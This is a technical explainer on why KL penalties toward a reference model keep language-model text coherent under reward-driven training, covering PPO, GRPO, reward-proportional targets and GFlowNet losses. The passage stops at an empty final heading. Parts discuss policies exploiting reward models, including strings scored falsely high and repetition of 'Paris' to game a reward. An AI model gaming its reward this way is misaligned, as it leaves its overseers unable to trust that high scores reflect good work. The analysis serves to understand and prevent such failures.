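# The role of KL regularisation in keeping text coherent under reward-driven training

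## Language models, rewards and KL divergence

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from books and the internet, then usually learns to imitate example conversations, and finally learns from rewards. In this last stage, the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This can improve a model on nearly anything a score can measure, from politeness to mathematics. But strong pressure to raise the score can also ruin the model's prose. The model may start to repeat itself, mix languages or produce strings of words that no person would write, because such text happens to score well.

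The usual safeguard is KL regularisation, a penalty on how far the model's probabilities move from those of a frozen earlier copy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the mathematicians who introduced the measure in 1951. It is an open question whether the penalty is necessary. Many recent methods for training models to reason omit it, and some methods train a model to sample responses in proportion to their reward instead of seeking the highest reward, which changes the penalty's role.

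### How a model assigns probability to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ:

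π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If "the" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "cat" has probability 0.1 after "the", and "slept" has probability 0.2 after "the cat", then the response "the cat slept" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. Because the probabilities are multiplied, one bizarre token is enough to make a whole response very improbable. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so in practice people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

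The symbol π stands for the policy: the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

### Training on sampled responses

At each step of reward-driven training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward function r(x, y) scores each response y to its prompt x. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. It may also be a verifiable reward, such as a check that the final answer to a sum is correct. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage (how much better it scored than expected) and adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of responses with positive advantage more likely and those of responses with negative advantage less likely. The policy learns only from the responses it sampled.

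The two dominant algorithms are PPO and GRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, originally for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO uses an additional network to estimate the expected reward and takes several gradient steps on each batch. To discourage large updates, it clips the change in each action's probability, where an action is a token in the case of a language model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which replaces the additional network with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct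 ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

Both algorithms raise expected reward. If nothing else enters the objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however they read. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small GPT-2 model to continue passages from books, with a reward from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. They expected incoherent continuations if nothing constrained the policy, and in their runs a policy that moved further from its starting point earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the typical symptoms of such over-optimisation: repeated text, switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that ends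 in an extremely wrong answer.

### KL divergence and its two directions

To limit drift one first has to measure it. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over samples from P. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

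For language models, Q is usually the reference model, π_ref, a frozen model that is normally the policy's starting point. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "tea", "coffee" and the nonsense word "zq", and a prompt ends "Would you like some". The reference model splits its probability almost evenly between "tea" and "coffee" and gives "zq" a probability of 0.001. One policy almost never produces "coffee", while another still produces both drinks but produces "zq" half the time.

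| | tea | coffee | zq | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowed policy | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 2.75 |
| Garbling policy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The divergence from the narrowed policy to the reference is 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.500) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.499) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.001), which is 0.690 − 0.006 + 0, or about 0.68 nats. In the other direction, from reference to policy, the middle term is 0.499 × ln(0.499/0.001), or about 3.10, and the total is 2.75 nats.

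KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the reverse KL divergence, which people usually mean when they name no direction. It is large when the policy often produces text that is improbable under the reference model, as garbled text tends to be. It rises fairly little when the policy drops good options. For example, a policy that said only "tea" would have a reverse KL of just ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), grows without limit as the policy's probability for "coffee" falls towards zero, but it barely rises when the policy gives some probability to nonsense. People therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of probable responses.

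The direction of the KL penalty matters in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the policy too random for the task. Pinsker's inequality applies to both directions: if either divergence is below δ, no outcome's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than √(δ/2). *TMPO* (2026), on diffusion models, therefore overstates the difference when it uses this inequality to credit forward KL with a special guarantee of diversity. The directions differ mainly at larger divergences, as in the table, and on rare outcomes, for which this absolute bound is too loose to help.

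The terms forward and reverse KL also apply when Q is the target distribution a training method is trying to reach, rather than the reference model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that forward KL is then impractical to compute, because it requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. Even FlowRL, a method for reward-proportional training, therefore minimises reverse KL. A frozen reference model avoids this problem because anyone who has the model can sample from it.

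### The penalised objective

The standard objective subtracts the divergence from the reward:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty for drift relative to the reward. With β = 0 only reward counts, and with a very large β the policy barely leaves its starting point. The policy that maximises J is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward. On a single response the penalty is β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). If β = 0.1 and a response is 148 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 5 and the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

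PPO for language models usually subtracts this penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds the divergence to the loss as a separate term, which Shao and colleagues weighted by β = 0.04. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

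They also gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. The third reason applied to their style tasks, in which people judged only the style of a continuation, so they relied on the KL term "to encourage coherence and topicality". The reward was never meant to measure coherence, and the penalty had to supply it. This case is much narrower than reward-driven training in general, and the penalty might matter less for coherence when the reward does depend on readable text.

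### A penalty on drift is not a limit on each step

PPO also restrains the policy through clipping, which is easily confused with the KL penalty because the terms are similar. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy no longer matches π_old, the model that generated the batch. PPO therefore tracks the ratio π/π_old for each token and removes the incentive to push it outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token in a good response had probability 0.10 under π_old, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain. Clipping takes less computation than the trust region it replaces, which explicitly limits how far one update may move the policy from π_old. However, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping does not bound the KL divergence.

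The crucial difference lies in what happens next. The updated policy writes the next batch and so becomes the new π_old, and the trust region moves along with it. A run can respect the limit at each of a thousand updates and still finish a long way from where it began. The reference model stays put, so a penalty on divergence from it grows as the drift accumulates. (Even "frozen" has exceptions. In the iterative version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round.)

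Some of the confusion goes back to the original PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues tested a "KL penalty" as an alternative to clipping, but they measured divergence from π_old and used seven simulated robot tasks. Clipping did best, with a normalised score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best KL penalty and −0.39 with neither. Those results are about limiting step size, and are not evidence about whether a language model needs to be kept close to its starting point. Later papers still mix the terms. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region by the divergence from a "fixed reference policy" but gives π_old as the typical choice.

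Either restraint can operate without the other. *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025) ran GRPO with a soft trust region around π_old and no KL penalty (β = 0). Conversely, Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 when the algorithm computes the update, so clipping never takes effect and, of the two restraints, only the KL penalty operates. This seems to be true of *DeepSeekMath*, which updated the policy once after each round of sampling, even though the GRPO formula contains both terms.

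### Coherence, diversity and stability

When people say that a run "collapsed" they may mean any of three things.

A response is coherent if it reads as well-formed, connected language. One measure of coherence is perplexity under another language model, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the other model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled text has high perplexity, but text that loops can have very low perplexity because repeated phrases are easy to predict, so an evaluation should also count repeated phrases. Human readers, or a language model acting as a judge, can catch problems that both measures miss.

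A policy can lose coherence even when training is stable and its outputs are varied. Suppose the reward counts cheerful words. The reward climbs smoothly and the parameter updates stay small, but the policy learns to write strings like "joy wonderful sunshine delight superb" instead of sentences, with different words in a different order each time.

Diversity is a property of the distribution of responses to a prompt. It can be measured directly by counting the different answers in a fixed number of samples. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses the coverage of distinct correct solutions in 64 samples. A common indirect measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If one policy solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems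 and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k depends on both diversity and skill, so a low value alone does not show which is lacking.

Mode collapse is a loss of diversity in which the policy concentrates on a few of the good responses available. For example, a policy might answer every request for a poem with the same good sonnet about autumn. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reward improving, the KL divergence settling, and individual outputs scoring highly during such a run. Because each output can be good on its own, no metric that grades one output at a time can detect the problem.

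Stability is a property of the training run. Engineers watch for sudden falls in the reward and spikes in the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the parameter change computed from a batch. They may also repeat a run with other random seeds to see whether the result is similar. For example, a policy might be trained on mathematics with a checker that accepts an answer only inside a box at the end. If one oversized update makes the policy stop using the box, the gradient norm spikes and the reward drops from 0.7 to almost nothing within a few steps, even though the solutions are as fluent and varied as before.

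## Sampling in proportion to reward, with and without a reference model

The penalised objective J(π) has exactly one best policy. For a given prompt, it produces each response y with probability

p\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The partition function Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target distribution p\* is what training would produce if it succeeded completely.

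### Deriving the target

The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of it. Write the KL divergence as an average over the policy's responses:

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × E[ ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) ) ) ]

The denominator equals Z × p\*(y), so

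J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ p\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals p\* and positive otherwise, so J has its unique maximum at p\*. This result requires Z to be finite, which any reward with an upper bound guarantees. If the network cannot represent p\* exactly, maximising J means getting as close to p\* as possible in reverse KL.

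The penalty and the last line of the proof use different divergences. The penalty measures the distance from the policy to the reference model, which is zero at the start of training. The last line measures the distance from the policy to the target. Training reduces the second divergence by letting the first grow.

Z is a sum over more responses than any computer could list, but it cancels when we compare two responses:

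p\*(y₁) / p\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β )

With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.2 more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The weight on reward, λ = 1/β, is often easier to work with, and is 10 here.

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

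### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The reference model is the prior, and exp( r(y)/β ) is the likelihood. Suppose β = 1 and r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. A text that is 90% likely to be inoffensive then keeps 0.9 of its prior weight, and one that is 5% likely keeps 0.05. Rescaling the weights gives the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training with a KL penalty fits the policy to this posterior, a procedure called variational inference.

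This reading separates the choice of a target from the attempt to reach it. When a trained model writes badly, either the target contained bad text or training missed the target. One can also reach a target without training. For instance, one can get a model that never swears by sampling from the reference model and discarding every text that contains a curse word. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so they stay as fluent as before.

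Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalised method works because it matches a target distribution. They observe that maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that match a target distribution without maximising reward work well. But their main example of such a method, Generative Distributional Control, also builds the pretrained model into its target. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether having a target distribution is enough or whether the target has to contain a reference model.

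One commenter on the blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, objected to the whole approach. The commenter argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best, with no randomness, and that anything else we want, such as variety, belongs in the reward. To this commenter, staying close to the original distribution felt like "more of a hack". Another replied that good enough feedback may never exist for complex tasks, in which case staying close to existing text protects against bad feedback. For coherence, the disagreement is about whether the reward already covers what the reference model supplies.

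### Dropping the reference has two meanings

In reward-maximising training, dropping the reference model means setting β to 0. If several responses then share the top score, any distribution over them is optimal, and Dymetman stresses that the objective favours none of these distributions over the others. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a policy that writes clear, correct solutions gets the same reward as one that writes garbled text followed by the correct answer.

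In the blog post's example, a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. It ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, although a policy that wrote varied, fluent sentences with one "Paris" in each would also have earned a perfect score. The objective allowed incoherent text but did not require it, and the outcome depended on the path that training took.

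In theory, even a tiny penalty settles such ties. Dymetman proves that with a pass/fail reward, the target approaches the reference model restricted to passing responses as β goes to zero. If the reference model gives the only two correct solutions probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the target gives them 75% and 25%. A garbled response that also happened to pass, with a reference probability of 10⁻¹², would stay negligible. A tiny penalty gives less protection when rewards are graded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that in this case the target concentrates, in the same limit, on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model supports. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so this condition doesn't exclude any response, even a garbled one.

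Reward-proportional training can also do without a reference model, but the result is different. Its target is then exp( λr(y) ) / Z. This is the formula for p\* with a reference model that gives every string the same probability. The KL divergence to such a uniform distribution over N strings is ln N minus the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability), so the penalised objective becomes, up to a constant,

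E[ r(y) ] + β × entropy(π)

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms for robots and games use this entropy bonus to encourage exploration. For text, using it without a reference model is equivalent to using a reference model that assigns every string the same probability. All top-scoring strings, including garbled ones, are then equally likely under the target distribution. A model that matches this target must sometimes produce incoherent text that scores well, whereas a model that only maximises reward can do so but doesn't have to.

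### The argument that a reference is needed

The case for a reference model in reward-proportional training rests on three premises:

1. Nearly all strings of tokens are incoherent.
2. The reward does not push incoherent strings down far enough to make up for their number.
3. Training brings the policy close to its target.

If all three hold, training without a reference model produces incoherent text.

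Simple counting supports the first premise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. If a fluent text has about 30 plausible choices at each position, then 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, of these strings are fluent, which is fewer than one in 10⁶⁴. The figure of 30 is a reasonable guess. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens that models choose among. At the start of a response, it could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for the same kind of model after alignment training. Readers would accept more continuations than a model tends to write, so the true number may be higher. Even with 1,000 choices per token, only about one string in 10³⁴ would be fluent.

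Suppose the reward is 1 for every fluent string and 0 for every other, and the target distribution is proportional to exp(15r). Each fluent string then has a weight of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, and each incoherent string has a weight of e⁰ = 1. The fluent strings have a total weight of about 10³⁶, against 10⁹⁴ for the rest, so fluent text receives about 10⁻⁵⁸ of the probability. A policy that matched this target would in practice never write a readable sentence, even though the reward detects fluency perfectly.

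λ would have to exceed about 148, which is 20 × ln(50,000/30), for fluent text to get more than half of the probability. This threshold grows by about 7.4 with every token, so a response of 1,000 tokens would need a λ of more than 7,400.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives the same quantity in general form. Shen's upper bound on how much reward a policy loses when it trains with an entropy bonus includes the term

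β × H × ln( |A| / |A\*|^(1/H) )

where H is the length of the response, |A| the size of the vocabulary and |A\*| the number of optimal responses. In the 20-token example this comes to 148β. Since the reward only runs from 0 to 1, the bound promises nothing until β falls below 1/148.

### Two targets that share a name

The result is different if the target is proportional to r itself. Incoherent strings have a reward of 0, so all the probability goes to fluent strings without the need for a large λ.

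People describe both targets as sampling "in proportion to reward". *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the phrase for a target of exp(λr), with λ = 15, before multiplying by a reference model. The two targets coincide only if we redefine the reward. Because r = exp(ln r), sampling in proportion to r is the same as using the exponential target with ln r as the reward and λ = 1. A reward of 0 then becomes an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, whereas without the redefinition the exponential target gives it a weight of 1.

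The two targets also respond differently when a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1 leaves the exponential target unchanged, since every weight grows by the same factor. With the target proportional to r, fluent strings would then have a weight of 2 and incoherent ones a weight of 1, and the incoherent strings would receive almost all of the probability. For fluent text to receive at least half of the probability in the 20-token example, the reward for an incoherent string would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so even one in a million would be far too high. A target proportional to r therefore protects coherence only if the reward for incoherent text is zero or negligibly above it.

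### Where the premises can fail

The first premise depends on which strings the policy can produce. It fails if the response is a single move from a short list, or if most of the available tokens are acceptable. In a synthetic test with 100,000 possible actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

Length also matters. If a policy has a probability ε of choosing an invalid token at each step, a response of T tokens avoids them all with probability (1 − ε)^T, as Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE*. With ε = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only 0.03% for 8,192 tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using PPO with entropy bonuses of several strengths. On mathematics problems, mild bonuses improved accuracy with a 512-token limit on responses, but every bonus reduced it with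 limits of 4,096 tokens or more. Accuracy can fall for reasons other than incoherence, but these results follow the pattern that the formula predicts.

One remedy is to restrict the entropy bonus to likely tokens. Huang and colleagues apply it either to the two most probable tokens or to the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. This narrows the space of strings to mostly plausible ones. However, the model's own probabilities determine which tokens count as plausible, so they act somewhat like a reference model that changes during training.

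The second premise fails when the reward excludes incoherent text, for example when the target is proportional to r and garbled code never passes its tests. Learned reward models are not guaranteed to exclude it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) fed 30,000 strings of random tokens to the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The strings did not all get the same minimum score. Their scores formed a single hump with a slight skew towards high values.

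The third premise is the hardest to judge because it depends on how the policy changes during training. The policy learns only from its own samples, so if it starts out fluent, it may never produce most of the incoherent strings that the target contains. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that in reward-maximising training with a pass/fail reward, policy-gradient methods converge to the optimal policy closest in KL divergence to the starting point, among those the network can represent. If so, training without a KL penalty would preserve the starting model's fluency.

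The "Paris" run is a counterexample in practice, since it had a pass/fail reward and still ended in repetition. A toy case from Dymetman, with five possible outputs of which three are valid, suggests why. One policy resembles the reference model restricted to valid outputs, but gives 7% of its probability to invalid ones. A second policy puts 88% on a single valid output and only 2% on invalid ones. The second earns more reward (0.98 against 0.93), and even with a KL penalty it scores higher once λ exceeds about 16, despite being much further from the ideal distribution. A network that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly may therefore score higher by concentrating on whichever outputs pass most reliably. Repeating "Paris" is a reliable way to include it, so this effect probably contributed to the repetition in that run.

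An explicit entropy bonus can also quickly push a policy towards incoherent text. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with an entropy bonus over the whole vocabulary. With a coefficient of 0.005, the model, which was fluent at the start, was producing largely meaningless strings by step 40, and its probabilities for the first token had become almost uniform. This did not happen with a coefficient of 0.001. (These coefficients are not values of β in the formula, because Jiang and colleagues averaged the bonus over the tokens of each response.)

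*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) estimated the divergence between PPO-trained models and their exact targets. It was around 1 nat in either direction in two settings, but between 14 and 19 nats in a third. At 14 nats, a typical sample from one distribution is about a million times less probable under the other. The third premise can thus be nearly true on one task and badly wrong on the next. A developer who relies on its failure to keep text coherent needs training to miss its target in a way that happens to preserve coherence.

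### What the reference model changes

Once the reference model is back in the target, the number of incoherent strings no longer matters, only the total probability the reference model gives them. Suppose it gives 0.1 to good text, 0.89 to ordinary text and 0.01 to gibberish. The reward term λr is 2 for good text and 0 for everything else, so the reward does not distinguish ordinary text from gibberish. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward term gives weights of 0.739, 0.89 and 0.01, which add up to 1.639. Dividing each weight by that total gives the first row of shares in the table.

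| | Good text | Ordinary text | Gibberish | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference probability | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Reward term λr | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Share of target without the exploit | 45% | 54% | 0.6% | – |
| Share of target with the exploit | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 98% |

Gibberish falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the ratio of ordinary text to gibberish stays at the reference model's 89 to 1. In this case, the text stays coherent entirely because of the reference model.

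The last column adds an exploit, a strange string to which the reward model mistakenly gives a very high score. The reference model produces it once in a billion samples, but e²⁵ is about 72 billion, so its weight is 72 and it takes about 98% of the target. With a reward term of 15 it would have taken only 0.2%. The reference model discounts strange text by a fixed factor, and a large enough reward can always pay that price. (Training might still never find the exploit. A run that samples 512 responses at each of 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of meeting it, if its probability stays at 10⁻⁹.)

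Strings of random-looking tokens are usually far too improbable under the reference model for their reward to make up for it. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find strings of up to 133 tokens that scored well with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best one scored about 1.9 more than an average response from Llama 2-chat, which served as the reference model, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. λ would have to be around 700 for this string to dominate the target distribution.

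Loops are penalised less, because a language model assigns high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. Suppose that the first occurrence of a phrase adds 30 nats to the penalty and each repetition adds 1. The penalty for fifty occurrences is then 79 nats, and with the same extra reward of 1.9, a λ of about 42 would be enough to offset it.

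## Where the reference model enters reward-proportional training methods

To sample responses in proportion to their reward, a policy has to match a target distribution whose partition function nobody can compute. Most methods for text borrow their training loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets). Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021, and researchers have used them to propose varied candidate molecules. The methods for text have no separate KL penalty, but nearly all of them include the reference model in the target distribution.

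### Trajectory balance

A GFlowNet models generation as a flow, like water through branching pipes. All the water enters at the empty response, and each pipe leads from a partial response to the same text with one more token. The policy's probabilities determine how much water goes down each branch. Training aims to make the amount that reaches each finished response y equal its weight R(y), a positive number the designer chooses. The total inflow is then the sum of all the weights, Z, and the policy produces y with probability R(y)/Z.

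A chemist can assemble the same molecule in several orders, which complicates the equations. A language model can write a text in only one order, from left to right, so the condition is simply Z × π(y) = R(y). Trajectory balance, a loss that Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes logarithms and squares the error:

loss(y) = ( ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y) )²

The expression inside the brackets is the gap. It is positive if the policy produces y too often and negative if it produces y too rarely. The loss is zero for every response only when the policy matches the target exactly.

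The designer can leave the reference model out, with R(y) = exp( λr(y) ), or include it, with R(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( λr(y) ). In the second case the gap becomes

ln Z + ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − λr(y)

Suppose a maths problem has only three possible responses. Correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, λ is 2, and training starts from the reference model.

| | Clear, wrong | Clear, correct | Garbled, correct |
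| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference and starting probability | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Weight with the reference model | 0.600 | 2.882 | 0.074 |
| Target with the reference model | 16.9% | 81.0% | 2.1% |
| Gap at the start | +1.27 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Probability after one update | 48.4% | 50.6% | 1.03% |
| Target without the reference model | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

The weights add up to 3.556, so ln Z is 1.27. Before the update, the policy equals the reference model, so the log-ratio is zero and the gap is 1.27 for the wrong response and 1.27 − 2 = −0.73 for both correct ones. The update in the table is one gradient descent step of size 0.25 on the three logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), averaged over the policy's samples. It moves about 12 percentage points of probability from the wrong response to the clear correct one. The garbled response's probability hardly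 changes because the policy rarely samples it. The average gap over the policy's samples equals the KL divergence from the policy to the target, and it falls from 0.47 to 0.26 nats.

Further updates would bring the policy to the target, where the clear correct response is 39 times as likely as the garbled one, as under the reference model. Without the reference model, the target makes them equally likely. The garbled response then starts with a gap of −3.85, the largest of the three, so the loss raises its probability sharply each time the policy samples it.

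With real text, a training method has to estimate Z. Some methods train a small network to predict ln Z from the prompt. Others average λr + ln π_ref − ln π over a batch of responses sampled for the same prompt, because at the optimum this expression equals ln Z for every response.

### The same optimum as a KL penalty

When the weight includes the reference model, the target is the p\* of the previous section, which is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The connection goes further than a shared optimum. Multiply the gap by −β, where β = 1/λ:

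−β × gap = r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β × ln Z

The first two terms are the penalised reward of a single response. The third is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it acts as a baseline. If the policy trains on its own fresh samples, the average trajectory-balance update therefore points in the same direction as an ordinary policy-gradient update on the penalised reward, even though the penalty is in the target rather than the objective.

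Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, proved an equivalence that also covers samples from other sources. Relative trajectory balance is the version of the loss with a reference model. Trust-PCL is a KL-regularised method that Nachum and colleagues published in 2018 for continuous control problems such as moving simulated robots. Its loss is β² times the relative trajectory balance loss, and this constant factor doesn't change the optimum. In Trust-PCL, β × ln Z is the value of the starting state, which is the highest expected penalised reward that a policy can achieve from there.

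Because of this proof, Deleu and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues, who introduced relative trajectory balance in 2024. Venkatraman and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty matches targets inaccurately. In their toy task, the starting model generated points in 25 equally likely clusters, and the target gave the clusters unequal weights. The KL-penalised run seemed to miss some clusters. Deleu and colleagues traced this to the reward, which had given that run a different target. With a corrected reward and comparable training data, REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, recovered the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance. They still expect relative trajectory balance, the more advanced loss, to help on harder tasks.

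If a GFlowNet method has a reference model in its target and the PPO or GRPO baseline has a weak KL penalty or none, a comparison between them partly measures the effect of the penalty. A fair test of the loss itself needs a baseline with an equally strong penalty.

One practical advantage of trajectory balance over standard policy gradients is that the policy can learn from old samples or another model's samples without changing the optimum. This works because the gap is zero for every response at the optimum, regardless of where the response came from.

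### A language model's likelihood as the reward

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced GFlowNet training for large language models. Its first task, generating a random integer between 0 and 100, needs no reference model in the target. When asked for such a number, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model made choices that were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 nats. PPO with an equal reward for every valid number taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. Once every sample earns the same reward, the average policy gradient is zero, so nothing corrects the skew. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001 nats.

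The result clearly demonstrates diversity but shows little about coherence in prose, because only about a hundred outputs are acceptable and the target excludes every other string.

For longer text, they used a language model's own likelihood as the weight. One example is a story with a missing middle. It begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the policy has to supply a sentence in between, such as "She ate a mouse". The weight of a candidate sentence is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole story. This is a product of two factors (apart from the probability of the opening, which is the same for every candidate):

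- the probability of the middle sentence after the opening, which is π_ref(y)
- the probability of the ending after the opening and the middle, which has the role of exp( λr(y) ).

The target is again a reference model's probability multiplied by a reward, but here one language model supplies both. A garbled sentence has a tiny reference probability, so it would have to make the ending much more predictable to gain a meaningful share of the target.

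Their sentence-continuation experiment, with GPT-2 XL, rewards likelihood alone. The policy learns to write the next sentence with probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(1/T), where the temperature T is below 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every sentence's probability before renormalising, which favours likely sentences. Programs usually approximate this by sharpening each token's distribution separately, but this method cannot account for a likely first word leading to an unlikely sentence. Hu and colleagues chose this kind of target because likely sentences tend to be fluent, and they list greater diversity among the benefits of GFlowNet training. The experiment tests whether a policy can match a difficult target, but it cannot show whether text would stay coherent without a reference model, since the reference model provides the entire reward.

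Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of fluency, and sharpening can magnify its errors. Suppose a model gives one repetitive sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000 and spreads the rest evenly over a trillion ordinary sentences. Squaring the probabilities gives the repetitive sentence a weight of 10⁻⁸ and all the ordinary sentences together a weight of about 10⁻¹², so the repetitive sentence makes up 99.99% of the target. A reference model protects coherence best when the target keeps its probabilities roughly as they are.

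A policy may also fail to match a well-chosen target. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that language models trained with GFlowNet losses still tend to converge on a few openings and favour certain lengths, partly because the learning signal for early tokens is too weak.

### Adding an external reward

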